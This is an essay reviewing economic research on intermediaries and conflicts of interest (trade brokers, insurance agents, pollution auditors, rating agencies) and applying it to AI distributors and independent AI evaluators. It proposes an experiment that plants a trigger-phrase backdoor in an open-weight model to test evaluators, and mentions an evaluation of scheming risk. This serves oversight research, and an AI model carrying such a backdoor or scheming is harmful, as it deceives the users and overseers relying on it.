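Antràs and Costinot then let the island, which they call South, trade with a larger island, North. If Southern farmers still deal with Southern traders but those traders can sell in a common world market, everyone gains and the traders' share falls. If Northern traders instead come to the South and deal with farmers directly, output there rises because farmers find traders sooner. But Southerners can end up worse off if Northern traders bargain much harder than local ones and are not much more efficient.

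Each farmer is still right to accept a Northern trader's offer, since refusing means more searching. But the high margins attract more traders until the last one to enter only just covers its costs. Much of what the farmers give up therefore pays for traders' search time, which benefits no one. Farmers would be better off if they could all agree to refuse. Antràs and Costinot emphasize that in their model these losses are not a transfer from the poor island to the rich one.

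They also show that the margin of Southern traders before and after the change is enough to tell whether the South has gained. A government that wanted to know whether foreign AI distributors were helping its software companies could similarly look at what local distributors charge. But the basic version of the model assumes that each trader deals with one farmer at a time and that both know exactly what the goods are, whereas a cloud company deals with thousands of suppliers and often can't tell how good their products are. An extension with larger Northern traders gives them more bargaining power and can produce losses if they are inefficiently large.

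### When the supplier goes direct

A developer that sells enough abroad may decide it no longer needs a distributor. Suppose an office in Seoul would cost the developer $5 million a year and do everything the distributor does. If the distributor charges a 16 per cent commission, the office becomes cheaper once Korean sales pass about $31 million a year. In the model in *The Role of Intermediaries in Facilitating Trade* (Ahn, Khandelwal and Wei, 2010), exporters also choose whether to sell directly or through an intermediary based on their productivity, and intermediaries matter more in markets that are harder to enter.

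A distributor that is good at finding customers therefore becomes unnecessary to the developer sooner. *The Traders' Dilemma* (Ellis, 2005) looked for this effect among manufacturers in Xi'an, China, that exported through trading companies. Interviewers asked 86 of them to rate their trader on 18 services and to say how likely they were to end the relationship in the next few years. The ratings were weighted by how important each service was to the manufacturer. Up to a score slightly above the middle of the scale, manufacturers who received better service were less likely to want to leave. Above that score, better service went with a greater wish to leave, and the average trader's score was above it.

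Ellis also found that an unpredictable foreign market protected good traders who mainly handled shipping and paperwork. For these traders, the link between good service and the manufacturer's wish to leave disappeared in unpredictable markets and was strongest in long relationships. Nothing he measured protected traders whose job was to find new customers. Once they had found the customers, the manufacturer had little left to learn from them.

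This is fairly weak evidence. The sample was small, performance explained at most a tenth of the variation in the wish to leave, and the result for finding new customers was only marginally significant. Manufacturers reported what they expected to do, and many may not have done it. Successful exporters may also have been happier with their traders and readier to sell on their own. Still, Ellis cites an earlier study of 273 Danish manufacturers, 74 of which had changed their arrangements over five years. About half of those had switched to another intermediary, and the rest had taken over the work themselves.

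AI developers should find it easier to drop distributors that mostly introduce customers than those that keep the product running. If a reseller connects a model to a client's internal systems, trains the client's staff and answers their security questions, a developer that dropped the reseller would have to repeat that work for every client. That may be one reason resellers bundle such services with access, though customers often need the services anyway.

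Customers can also bypass an intermediary, by finding a product through it and then buying from the supplier. *Marketplace or Reseller* (Li and Lin, 2026) models a platform that faces this problem and can either host the supplier's product for a fee or buy it wholesale and resell it. Hosting exposes the platform to bypass, while reselling means buying stock before it knows how much it can sell, so the platform mixes the two. Access to an AI model costs nothing to store, so an AI distributor usually doesn't have to hold stock. It should therefore find reselling more attractive than a shop would, unless the developer makes it commit to large purchases in advance.

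The threat of bypass also makes steering more likely. In the first example, the distributor expected $150 in future profit from each customer. If there is an even chance that the developer will take over the customer anyway, the expected profit falls to $75. A 20 per cent chance of losing the customer then costs only $15, so the distributor steers. Inderst and Ottaviani similarly argue that today's commission weighs more with advisers who expect their market to shrink or become more competitive. They mention the British pension market, where commissions rose after the government opened it to competition in the late 1980s and a mis-selling scandal followed in the 1990s, although they acknowledge that much else was happening at the time.

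### When the distributor becomes a rival

In Rauch and Watson's *Network Intermediaries in International Trade* (2004), people with foreign contacts either use them to sell their own products or charge other producers for access. An earlier version, *Entrepreneurship in International Trade* (2002), suggests that many intermediaries built their contacts as employees in production or sales before setting up on their own. A small pilot survey supported this.

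Rauch and Watson conclude that intermediaries may have too little incentive to maintain and extend their networks. That would be a reason for governments to encourage large trading companies, as some have done in imitation of Japan's general trading houses. It also suggests that a distributor that launches its own product isn't necessarily cheating its suppliers. If using its contacts to sell its own products leads a distributor to invest more in those contacts, its suppliers may benefit too.

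Companies can use the same contacts to sell both a supplier's product and their own, as Samsung SDS does. Suppose that the distributor in the first example makes 100,000 sales a year, all of the developer's model, and earns $1.6 million in commission. Offering its own model would cost $500,000 a year. If 30,000 customers switched to it, the distributor would earn an extra $24 on each, or $720,000, for a net gain of $220,000. But the developer might respond by ending the contract, which would cost the distributor its $1.12 million of commission on the other 70,000 sales. Competing is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of losing the contract is below about 20 per cent.

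A distributor is likely to compete with its supplier if it can sell a rival product at a much higher margin than its commission, the product is cheap to develop, many customers would accept it, and the supplier can't easily retaliate. Some of these conditions are common in AI. A distributor can adapt an open-weight model instead of paying to train one from scratch, and it can draw on what it has learned from its customers.

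A distributor loses a commission whenever a customer switches to its own product, which limits its incentive to favour that product. Etro (2023), in *e-Commerce platforms and self-preferencing*, surveys models of online platforms that sell their own products beside those of other sellers, and argues that harmful favouritism requires conditions that are rarely met. When the outside sellers compete hard with each other, the platform gains from introducing its own version only if customers benefit too. Suppose a product costs $60 to supply, and competing sellers charge $76 and pay a $16 commission. A platform that sells an identical copy at $76 also makes $16, so it gains nothing by pushing the copy. In the first example, the distributor could make $40 on its own model because the market price was $100, well above cost. Leading AI developers have few close rivals, and if they charge high margins,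 distributors have a strong reason to copy their models.

Customers can gain when a distributor copies a developer's product, but they lose if the distributor hides the original or recommends the copy to people it doesn't suit. Developers that expect to be copied may also invest less in new products.

### Should distributors be allowed to sell their own products?

The Ending Platform Monopolies Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2021, would have stopped dominant online platforms from selling their own products. The argument for such a ban is that a platform with its own products has both the motive and the means to disadvantage other sellers. Bedre-Defolie and Anderson, in *Online trade platforms*, set out conditions under which running a platform while selling on it may harm both consumers and the sellers who depend on the platform. One worry is that selling its own products gives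 a platform more reason to raise its commission. A higher commission makes outside products more expensive, so the platform loses some commission as customers leave, but some of those customers buy the platform's own version instead.

Hagiu, Teh and Wright (2022), in *Should platforms be allowed to sell on their own marketplaces?*, found that banning platforms from selling their own products alongside other sellers' can leave consumers worse off, even if the platform copies those sellers' products and favours its own. If an AI distributor had to choose between selling its own model and a developer's, it might drop the developer's, which would give customers less choice, or drop its own, which would leave the developer with one fewer rival. The paper also found that preventing the copying and favouritism works better than a ban in the cases Hagiu, Teh and Wright consider most realistic.

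Narrower rules can also do harm. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Preferencing and Welfare in Hybrid Platforms*, found that a platform barred from favouring its own products may raise its commissions instead. This can drive away too many sellers and leave consumers worse off, although in other cases the rule attracts more sellers and benefits consumers. Li, Li and Luo (2026), in *Hybrid Platform Competition*, found that competing platforms introduce their own products mainly to attract buyers and only secondarily to displace sellers.

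Another option is to restrict how the distributor may use the information it collects. Madsen and Vellodi (2021) modelled platforms that use data about demand for other sellers' products to decide what to launch themselves. According to Luohan Academy's *Insider Imitation*, a summary of their work, limiting the use of this data always led to more innovation in their model than breaking up the company. Unlike a separate company that only makes products, a platform that earns fees from other sellers has a reason to hold back its own products.

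Most of these models are about online shops, where a regulator can check how the site ranks products. An AI reseller would do much of its steering in meetings, where a consultant explains why one model would suit the client better. A rule against favouring the reseller's own model would be hard to enforce there, and a ban on selling its own model would be easier to check. Hagiu and colleagues' finding that narrower rules work better applies to rules that prevent favouritism, so it may not hold for AI resellers. However, a ban would do more harm in a country with few distributors, especially if they are also the country's main AI companies.

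### Could an evaluator compete with a developer?

An evaluator that examines a developer from the inside may learn how the developer trains its models, what its safeguards miss and which problems it has not solved. It could use that knowledge to compete, but less easily than a distributor could, because it has no stream of customers to steer and training a leading model costs far more than most evaluators can afford. It would be more likely to sell a product that developers and their customers already buy, such as software that monitors AI systems. It could also sell advice to a rival developer, or lose the staff who know the most. Rauch and Watson's intermediaries who learned as employees and then started their own businesses are a reasonable comparison.

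The evaluator also has more to lose. Suppose that it earns $2 million a year from each of four developers, and that a monitoring tool based on what it learned from one of them would earn $3 million a year. If the developers find out, all four may shut it out, because each would fear the same treatment. It would then lose $8 million a year, so a 38 per cent chance of being shut out by all four is enough to deter it. If a large consulting firm earned only $2 million a year from evaluating AI as a sideline and faced the same prospects for the tool, even certain exclusion wouldn't deter it, unless the scandal also hurt its other business.

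An evaluator with a competing product may have a reason to judge a developer too harshly, and one that depends on the developer's fees has a reason to be too lenient. In a firm with both incentives, they might partly cancel out, but outsiders could not tell by how much. Developers that distrust such a firm will also share less information with it, so its reports will be less informative even if it never misuses what they share.

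Developers can bypass evaluators too. After watching an outside team test its models for several years, a developer can hire some of the team and run similar tests itself, perhaps more cheaply and with better access. If it only wants to find problems, it may then have little reason to keep paying outsiders. But its own staff cannot give an independent verdict, so evaluators are harder to replace where regulators or customers insist on one.

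## Controlled experiments on auditors and commission-paid advisers

Economic models predict that auditors will bias their reports in favor of the companies they audit when those companies choose and pay them. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested this prediction, and a remedy, on pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

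### Paying pollution auditors from a common pool

Since 1996 Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to hire an outside auditor, which visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution and reports to the state regulator. Auditors could not serve the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify them for filing false reports. But factories chose their own auditors and paid them about $480 on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about $800. Many auditors were evidently skipping measurements, and the regulator reviewed their reports mostly as a formality.

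Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year trial of a different system. The trial covered all 473 factories in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that needed this kind of audit. The researchers randomly assigned 233 factories to the new system for 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 kept hiring their own auditors. In the new system, the researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each factory and paid the auditor a flat $900 from a central pool. Staff from independent engineering colleges then repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. In the second year, an auditor's fee depended on how closely its readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half received $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

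Late in the second year the colleges also back-checked some of the factories that hired their own auditors. Those auditors had reported 84.5 per cent of readings as within the legal limit, but the back-checks found that only 55.7 per cent were, so about 29 per cent of all readings falsely showed compliance. The auditors seem to have made up numbers that would not attract attention. For dust and soot from boilers, they reported 73 per cent of factories as between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, while the back-checks found only 19 per cent in that range.

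The new system cut the rate of false compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Auditors still misreported, placing 39 per cent of dust readings just under the limit, against 14 per cent in the back-checks. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once (15 of 34 in the second year), and the same firm reported compliance about 18 percentage points less often at factories in the new system. This is the study's most informative result, because it rules out the possibility that the new system simply attracted more honest firms.

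About six months after the last audit, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories in the new system. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and nearly all of it came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues explain that honest reports changed behaviour only where the regulator was likely to act on them. When the regulator found a reading more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the factory or cut off its power in over 70 per cent of cases, but it did so in under 10 per cent of cases when the reading was less than 1.5 times the limit.

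The estimate for pollution is less solid than the one for false reports. It depends partly on a few factories in the comparison group with extremely high readings, and it falls to 0.11 if the top 1 per cent of readings are capped. The researchers think those readings are genuine because the same factories had records of violations. They put the benefits at $7,300 per factory and the costs at $1,300, but call these numbers "far from definitive". The trial lasted only two years, and over a longer period the colleges might have started colluding with the auditors they checked.

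### Which part of the package worked?

In terms of the honesty condition, random assignment stopped a factory from dropping an auditor it disliked, the back-checks raised the chance of discovery, and the higher fee gave auditors more to lose. Duflo and colleagues introduced the first three parts together and had too few factories to test each separately.

The parts of the Gujarat reform also depend on one another. If factories still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring in work whatever the back-checks found. Without back-checks, an auditor could keep a higher fee without auditing more carefully, or pass some of it back to the factory. Gujarat's results are therefore not evidence that the common pool alone would work for AI.

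The bonus for accuracy is a partial exception, because it began a year after the rest. At factories in the new system, reported pollution fell in the first year, then rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus started, while reports from the other factories stayed flat. That suggests the bonus made auditors more honest, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They also showed auditors how the formula scored their first-year readings, so some may have responded to seeing how inaccurate they had been. The back-checks may also have helped, since auditors working under the old system reported more accurately after a surprise back-check at one of their factories.

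### Insurance agents on commission

The experiments closest to an AI distributor's situation concern life insurance. For *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents*, Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2017) sent trained shoppers to insurance agents in India to ask which policy to buy.

The agents could offer term insurance, which pays out only if the customer dies within a set period, or whole-life insurance, which adds a savings plan. The savings plan was a very bad deal. In an earlier version of the paper, Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2013) describe a policy from India's largest insurer that cost a 35-year-old man about $500 a year for 16 years. He could have bought term insurance for about $55 a year and put the rest into government savings certificates that paid 8 per cent. After 25 years he would have had 50 per cent more money, and his family would have received more if he had died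 at any point before then.

But the agent would have earned much less from the cheap policy. One insurer's partnership with a bank capped first-year commissions at 35 per cent for whole-life policies and 25 per cent for term policies. At those rates, the agent would make about $176 in the first year from the expensive policy and $14 from the cheap one.

The shoppers memorised scripts in which they asked for cover against risk and said they would rather save in a bank. In 60 pilot visits, agents recommended term insurance only 9 per cent of the time. In the main experiments they recommended the worse product in 60 to 90 per cent of visits, depending on what the shopper said.

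The researchers randomly gave some shoppers a mistaken belief about which policy suited them. Agents responded to that belief as much as to the shopper's actual needs, even when the more suitable policy would have paid them more. Apparently they didn't want to risk the sale by contradicting a customer. An AI reseller whose client arrives wanting a particular famous model has the same reason to agree.

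Shoppers who seemed to know less about insurance got worse advice, and those who mentioned having already spoken to another agent got better advice. Competition therefore seems to limit steering, at least when customers tell the agent they have talked to a competitor. Competition would help less in a country where only a few companies resell the leading AI models.

In July 2010, while the project was under way, India's insurance regulator began requiring agents to disclose their commissions on policies that tie savings to the stock market. Anagol and colleagues compared visits just before and just after the change. Agents became much less likely to recommend these policies and instead recommended whole-life policies, which paid higher commissions that they did not have to disclose. Because this was a comparison over time, something else that happened that summer could have contributed, but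 the shift is what one would expect from agents who wanted to avoid discussing their commissions. If a disclosure rule left out an AI distributor's own model, the distributor would probably shift its recommendations to that model.

There is similar evidence on drug companies' payments to doctors. *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, which reviews this research, reports that a 2012 US disclosure law had little effect on average payments but led to higher payments to fewer doctors. A Massachusetts disclosure law, however, reduced prescriptions of several kinds of drugs, both branded and generic.

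In the insurance experiments, the researchers varied what the shoppers said, but every agent worked on commission. The results show that commission-paid agents often gave terrible advice, but not how much better salaried agents would have done. Each agent also sold for a single insurer, so the experiments provide little evidence about advisers who choose between rival suppliers, as many AI distributors do. Agents may also do some good that the shoppers could not measure, by persuading people to buy insurance at all.

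Researchers could send similar shoppers to AI resellers quite cheaply. The shoppers would need a case with a clear right answer. For example, a model that runs only on the developer's servers would not suit a company whose data must never leave its building.

### Bias that auditors do not notice

Gujarat's auditors probably knew they were making up readings, but auditors can also come to believe a client's version of events. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 professional auditors at a large American accounting firm five invented cases that had no clear answer under the accounting rules. They told half that the company had hired them and half that an outside investor had. Auditors working for the company approved its accounts 29 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for those working for the investor.

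An 8-point gap is notable because the company was fictional and nobody earned anything by favouring it. The auditors also had reasons to be careful, since the consent form mentioned "Auditor independence and bias" and all of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen after its collapse. When Moore and colleagues asked what the right accounting would have been, the answers also leaned towards the company, but this difference was not statistically significant.

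A second experiment tested whether people could set the bias aside when paid to do so. The 112 participants, recruited around two universities in Pittsburgh, worked in groups of four: a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. They all read the same information about a company, which a panel of finance and accounting professors had valued at $14 million. After advising their clients, the agents gave the researchers a private valuation and earned $3 if it was within $3 million of the professors' figure. The sellers' agents still valued the company at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. Agents admitted their role had influenced them, but on average thought it had moved their valuation by less than $1 million.

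The researchers also varied how agents were paid. Some received a flat fee, some were paid according to the deal their client got, and some depended on the client for future business. The differences in pay had no significant effect on the private valuations, which could mean that taking a side matters more than money. But there were only about nine agents for each combination of role and pay, so the experiment could easily have missed a substantial effect.

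In a third experiment every agent got a flat fee, and the researchers varied how well agents knew their clients. Agents who never met the client leaned towards the client by $1.4 million on average, and those who did leaned by $3.5 million. This difference was also not quite significant, so it is only weak evidence that keeping agents and clients apart reduces bias.

These results matter because the honesty condition applies only to evaluators that deliberately shade their reports. Raising the penalty for a false report will not change what an evaluator reports if it sincerely shares the developer's view of a model. Paying evaluators from a common pool might still help if it made them feel that they worked for the public. But an evaluator that spends months in a developer's offices may come to see the model as the developer does, whoever pays the fee.

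### Disclosure that made advice worse

The most common remedy for a conflict of interest is to disclose it. Brundage and colleagues note that the AEF-1 standard for AI evaluations requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts, including financial dependence. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005) that disclosure can backfire.

Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes the experiment in detail. About half of the 147 students guessed the value of the coins in six jars, which they saw for about ten seconds from three feet away, and earned more for accurate guesses. The others were advisers, who could examine each jar closely and suggest a value. In one group, advisers also earned more when the guesser was accurate. In the other two groups, they earned more when the guess was too high. The guessers learned about this conflict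 of interest in only one of these two groups. The coins in each jar were worth $18.16 on average.

| | Shared interest | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Average guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average size of error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Guesser's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings per round | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

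Disclosure raised the average advice by $4. Guessers trusted the advice less, but the gap between the advice and their guesses grew by only about $2.50. According to Cain, advisers may have exaggerated more because they expected guessers to discount what they said, or because they felt free to exaggerate once guessers had been warned.

With disclosure, the average guess was almost exactly right, partly because the inflated advice happened to offset students' tendency to underestimate the jars. But individual guesses varied more, so the typical error was larger and the guessers earned less. The drop in earnings narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

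Cain therefore ran a second experiment with 261 people and a more familiar task, guessing the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. Each adviser kept the same partner for all four rounds and had to write out the disclosure by hand. The houses sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers who shared their partner's interest suggested about $204,500, those with a hidden conflict $236,000 and those with a disclosed conflict $255,000.

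A direct replication of the main house-price study in Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, again found that advisers gave more biased advice when their conflicts of interest were disclosed. Disclosure had little or no effect on recipients' estimates, their accuracy or how much they discounted the advice, but pooled data from the original study and the replication showed that it lost them money.

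*Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms* (Sah, 2019), by the researcher who ran that replication, reports several experiments in which disclosure sometimes increased bias and sometimes reduced it. Sah's explanation is that disclosure reminds advisers of the norms of their work, which makes them more careful if they think clients come first and less careful if they think everybody looks after themselves. AI evaluation is a young profession, and it isn't obvious which of these norms evaluators have adopted.

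Outside the laboratory, people often make little use of the disclosures they receive. In *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review*, John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 838 reviewers of 1,480 manuscripts at a medical journal to see or not see authors' declared conflicts. Maderer (2019), writing for Carnegie Mellon University, reports that seeing the declarations had no effect on the reviewers' recommendations or on seven other ratings of a paper's quality, even when the authors had declared a conflict. In *Patient responses to physician disclosures of industry conflicts of interest*, Rose, Sah and colleagues (2021) mailed patients information about their doctors' industry ties. The patients learned something from it, but Rose and colleagues warn against expecting them to allow for a doctor's possible bias when making decisions.

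Cain and Banker (2020) argue that the experiments most favourable to disclosure make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Cain has an interest in defending the original result, but their argument fits what Moore and colleagues found. If the bias is unintentional, the adviser sounds sincere, and a reader has little idea how much to discount the advice.

An official who reads that a developer paid for a safety evaluation is in much the same position as the journal's reviewers. The disclosure is useful because it lets others look for patterns across many reports, but it probably won't correct the official's reading of any single report.

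### An experiment on AI evaluators

No published experiment appears to have varied who pays or selects an AI evaluator. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (November 2026) calls for research into when, why and how evaluators can be swayed, and how conflicts of interest affect their judgement.

Repeating the Gujarat experiment with AI developers would be difficult because there are so few leading ones to randomise. Researchers could randomise the testers instead. They would plant flaws in an open-weight model, for example by training it to give dangerous instructions whenever a prompt contains a certain phrase, and hire professional testers to examine it. Half the testers, chosen at random, would work for a client who plays the developer and decides, after reading their report, whether to hire them for a second paid job. The other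 half would work for a pool that assigns the second job by lottery.

A second random split would separate two parts of the Gujarat package. Half of the testers in each group would know that somebody would check a fifth of their work and that their pay depended on the result. The main outcome would be the share of planted flaws that each tester reports to the client. As in the company-valuation experiment, the researchers would also reward testers for an accurate private estimate of how dangerous the model is. A tester who reports few flaws but privately thinks the model is dangerous is deliberately underreporting. One who reports few and thinks it is safe may have missed the flaws or come to share the client's view, and comparing the original two groups would show how much the client matters.

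If individuals vary as much as the professional auditors did in the experiment, a study needs roughly 115 people on each side to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an 8-point difference. Moore and colleagues had about 65 on each side, which is a reason to suspect that the true difference is smaller than 8 points. If each tester cost $2,000, 230 testers would cost $460,000. A government or a large foundation could afford that, but it would be hard to find so many skilled testers, and the stakes for them would still be much lower than for a firm whose biggest client might leave.

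### What a back-check can establish

In Gujarat, a second person could measure the same pollutant at the same chimney or drain a few days later. Pollution varies from day to day, but hundreds of these back-check readings together showed clearly what the auditors were doing.

A second evaluator can check some AI tests by repeating them. If one evaluator reports the average number of steps a model completed in a simulated cyberattack, another can run the same test on the same version and compare results. Gujarat's regulator already had the power to inspect factories, but an AI developer would have to keep that version available and give the second evaluator access. It may have little reason to do so unless a law or contract requires it.

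Apollo Research's verdict on the risk of scheming in GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to check. A second evaluator could rerun the tests, get the same answers from the model, and still disagree about whether they show scheming or whether an increase in risk is substantial. That disagreement would not show that either evaluator had slanted its findings. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently* notes that AI auditors lack shared standards, so there is often no agreed answer to compare a judgement with.

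Paying for accuracy would be risky in such cases. An evaluator whose bonus depended on matching a second evaluator's judgement would do best to report whatever it expected the other to say. If it found a strange and worrying behaviour that others were likely to miss, it would lose money by reporting it.

Back-checks would also miss tests that nobody ran. Gujarat's rules listed the pollutants that auditors had to measure, whereas an AI evaluator and a developer often decide together what to test. If the evaluator left out the one test that the model would have failed, repeating the others would still confirm the results. For now, a back-check could show whether an AI evaluator ran the tests it described, on the version it named, and got the scores it reported. Someone would still have to judge whether those were the right tests, and Brundage and colleagues point out that many of the experts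 best placed to do so own shares in the leading AI companies.

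## Observational studies of raters, auditors and traders that work across borders

Credit raters, accountants, factory inspectors and trading companies have worked across borders for decades, and economists have used their records to study conflicts of interest like those in the experiments. Because these intermediaries were not randomly assigned to their clients, each result has other possible explanations, some of which are plausible.

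### Bond ratings before and after issuers paid

Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), the two big American rating agencies, used to earn their money from investors. Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds in 1970, and S&P did the same in July 1974. For the four years in between, the same bond could have one rating from an agency that charged its issuer and another from an agency that did not. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978.

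Before July 1974 Moody's gave higher ratings than S&P. S&P's ratings then rose to match. The average rise was about 20 per cent of a rating category, equivalent to moving one bond in five up a category. The higher ratings cut the interest rate on the bonds by about 0.1 percentage points, which saved the average issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. Ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers were likely to pay higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating. The honesty condition predicts this, since those are the clients an agency would least like to lose.

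Because Moody's rated the same bonds throughout, a general improvement in companies' finances cannot explain why S&P's ratings rose to match. But companies may also tell an agency more when they pay it, in which case S&P's earlier ratings were too low because it lacked information. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014), which covers both agencies' switches, presents evidence for this explanation. Agencies that charged issuers came to predict default more accurately and earlier than those that charged investors, and their more optimistic ratings were followed by higher profits at the rated companies.

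Both explanations could be true. An agency could learn more about all its clients and still favour those that pay the most, and better predictions on average would not reveal the favouritism. A fee from an AI developer might likewise get the evaluator deeper access and also make it more lenient.

Evaluators paid by the users of their verdicts can also have a reason to be generous. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, a small American agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds that paid higher interest. Regulators make some investors hold more capital against poorly rated bonds, so an upgrade lets those investors collect the high interest without holding the extra capital. Similarly, a hospital that has already decided to buy an AI system and needs an evaluator's approval to satisfy its regulator would want a generous verdict.

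### Home bias in ratings of governments

Rating agencies also judge how likely governments are to repay their debts. Fuchs and Gehring (2017), in *The Home Bias in Sovereign Ratings*, collected monthly ratings of 143 governments and territories from 1990 to 2013, issued by nine agencies based in the United States, Canada, Germany, Cyprus, Japan and China. Fuchs and Gehring converted the ratings to a 21-point scale and predicted each one from the country's characteristics, such as income, growth, inflation, debt, past defaults and political stability. These characteristics explained 86 per cent of the variation in ratings.

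On average, an agency rated its home country 0.95 points higher than it would have rated a comparable foreign country. After the financial crisis of September 2008, the gap was 1.7 points. In 2013, Moody's gave the United States its top grade, while the Chinese agency Dagong rated the United States five grades lower and gave its own top grade to China.

Agencies were also more generous to countries with languages similar to their own. After the crisis, an increase in language distance equal to that between Dutch and Chinese, measured from the United States, was associated with a rating about half a point lower. Countries to which the home country's banks had lent heavily also got somewhat higher ratings, but there was little sign that diplomatic or military ties mattered. The home country's remaining advantage was no longer statistically significant once Fuchs and Gehring controlled for language,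 so they conclude that cultural familiarity explains most of the home advantage.

The evidence does not fit well with the explanation that agencies simply know more about familiar countries. Home agencies should then be the first to change their ratings when conditions change, but they seemed to react more slowly than foreign ones. Neither having an office in a country nor better public information about it reduced the effect of language. For the German agency Feri, the effect of language shrank and became insignificant when the analysis included survey data on how far Germans trust people from other European countries. This suggests that analysts read the same facts more optimistically when they trust the people concerned. However, the trust test covers only one agency, the estimate for home countries rests on only six countries, and nobody can fully observe an agency's private information.

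The agencies rated some governments on request and others without being asked. Among the four agencies that did a substantial amount of both, whether a government had requested its rating made no difference to the rating.

Pressure from the home government is another possible cause of home bias. Banks can use an agency's ratings to calculate their capital requirements only if the authorities recognise the agency, and agencies earn much of their income at home. Moody's made 57 per cent of its 2015 revenue in the United States, and Dagong got more than 95 per cent of its corporate rating revenue from Chinese clients. Two weeks after Egan-Jones downgraded the United States in 2012, the US Securities and Exchange Commission brought a case against it over statements in its 2008 application for recognition. S&P, which had downgraded the country in 2011, said a $5 billion government lawsuit was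 retaliation, but withdrew that claim when it settled in 2015. Both cases may have had merit, but an agency deciding whether to downgrade its own government would still have noticed them.

Home bias almost doubled when the crisis made government debt harder to judge. AI risk is even harder to judge, so trust and familiarity could have a large effect on an evaluator's conclusions about a foreign model.

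### Inspecting auditors in other countries

A Brazilian or Chinese company that sells shares in New York usually hires an auditor at home to check its accounts. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) must inspect every auditor of a company listed in the United States, but some governments refused to let it inspect auditors on their territory. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared foreign auditors that the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not.

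The auditors open to inspection did better on three measures. They more often issued a going-concern opinion, a warning that a company may not survive the next year. They reported more serious weaknesses in their clients' financial controls, and their clients' accounts showed fewer signs that managers had manipulated profits. Companies chose and paid the auditors in both groups, so the difference suggests that outside checks improve audits even without a common pool. The Gujarat trial could not establish this because it changed several things at once.

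Countries that keep American inspectors out may also have weaker courts or less strict regulators, which could explain some of the difference. *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality* (Fung, Raman and Zhu, 2017) provides evidence less open to this objection. It covers companies from 55 countries that did not sell shares in the United States but used auditors registered with the PCAOB. The auditors' work for these companies improved after a first inspection, by more than the prospect of inspection alone would explain. The PCAOB was not responsible for these audits, so inspections apparently changed how the firms worked in general.

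It is also hard to measure the quality of an audit from outside. *The Validity of Publicly Available Measures of Audit Quality* compares several common measures with the faults that PCAOB inspectors found in individual audits. Several measures held up, but audits that ended in a going-concern opinion had more faults, probably because auditors who have done poor work add a warning to protect themselves. Going-concern opinions, one of Lamoreaux's three measures, may therefore be misleading. For the same reason, the number of warnings in an AI evaluator's report would be a poor guide to how careful the evaluator was.

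China blocked PCAOB inspections for years. In December 2020 the United States passed a law that would stop trading in a company's shares if American inspectors could not examine its auditor for three years in a row, and Congress later shortened the period to two years. The two countries reached an agreement on inspections in August 2022. That autumn, PCAOB staff in Hong Kong examined audits by KPMG's mainland Chinese firm and PwC's Hong Kong firm, and in December the board announced that it had received complete access.

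The first reports came out in May 2023. The inspectors found that the auditors had collected too little evidence to support their opinions in all four KPMG audits they examined and in three of the four PwC audits. The rate across all audits the PCAOB examined that year was about 40 per cent. Eight audits are a tiny sample, and inspectors deliberately pick risky ones, but the findings were at least consistent with Lamoreaux's results.

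Inspectors can lose their independence too. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) describes cuts to the PCAOB's staff and budget and argues that there is reason to suspect pressure on it to go easy on the largest firms, but offers no direct evidence of such pressure. If the suspicion is correct, clean inspection results would be less informative about the auditors than they used to be, and foreign investors who rely on those results could do little about it.

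The United States was able to inspect China's auditors because Chinese companies wanted to sell shares in New York. A small country that wanted to inspect a foreign AI evaluator would have a much less valuable market to withhold.

### Auditing factories for foreign buyers

Clothing and toy brands hire private auditors to check whether the foreign factories that supply them use child labour, underpay workers or block fire exits. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analyses records that one of the world's largest such auditing firms provided on condition of anonymity. The records cover 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009.

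Short and colleagues compared audits of the same factory so that lasting differences between factories would not distort the results. The average audit found 6.5 violations. Auditors reported about 0.6 fewer, or 8 per cent, when the factory or its agent paid than when the foreign buyer paid. Teams that included someone who had audited the factory before reported 4 per cent fewer than teams that did not. The researchers allowed for how many audits each factory had already had, so the lower count from returning auditors was not simply the result of factories fixing their problems between visits.

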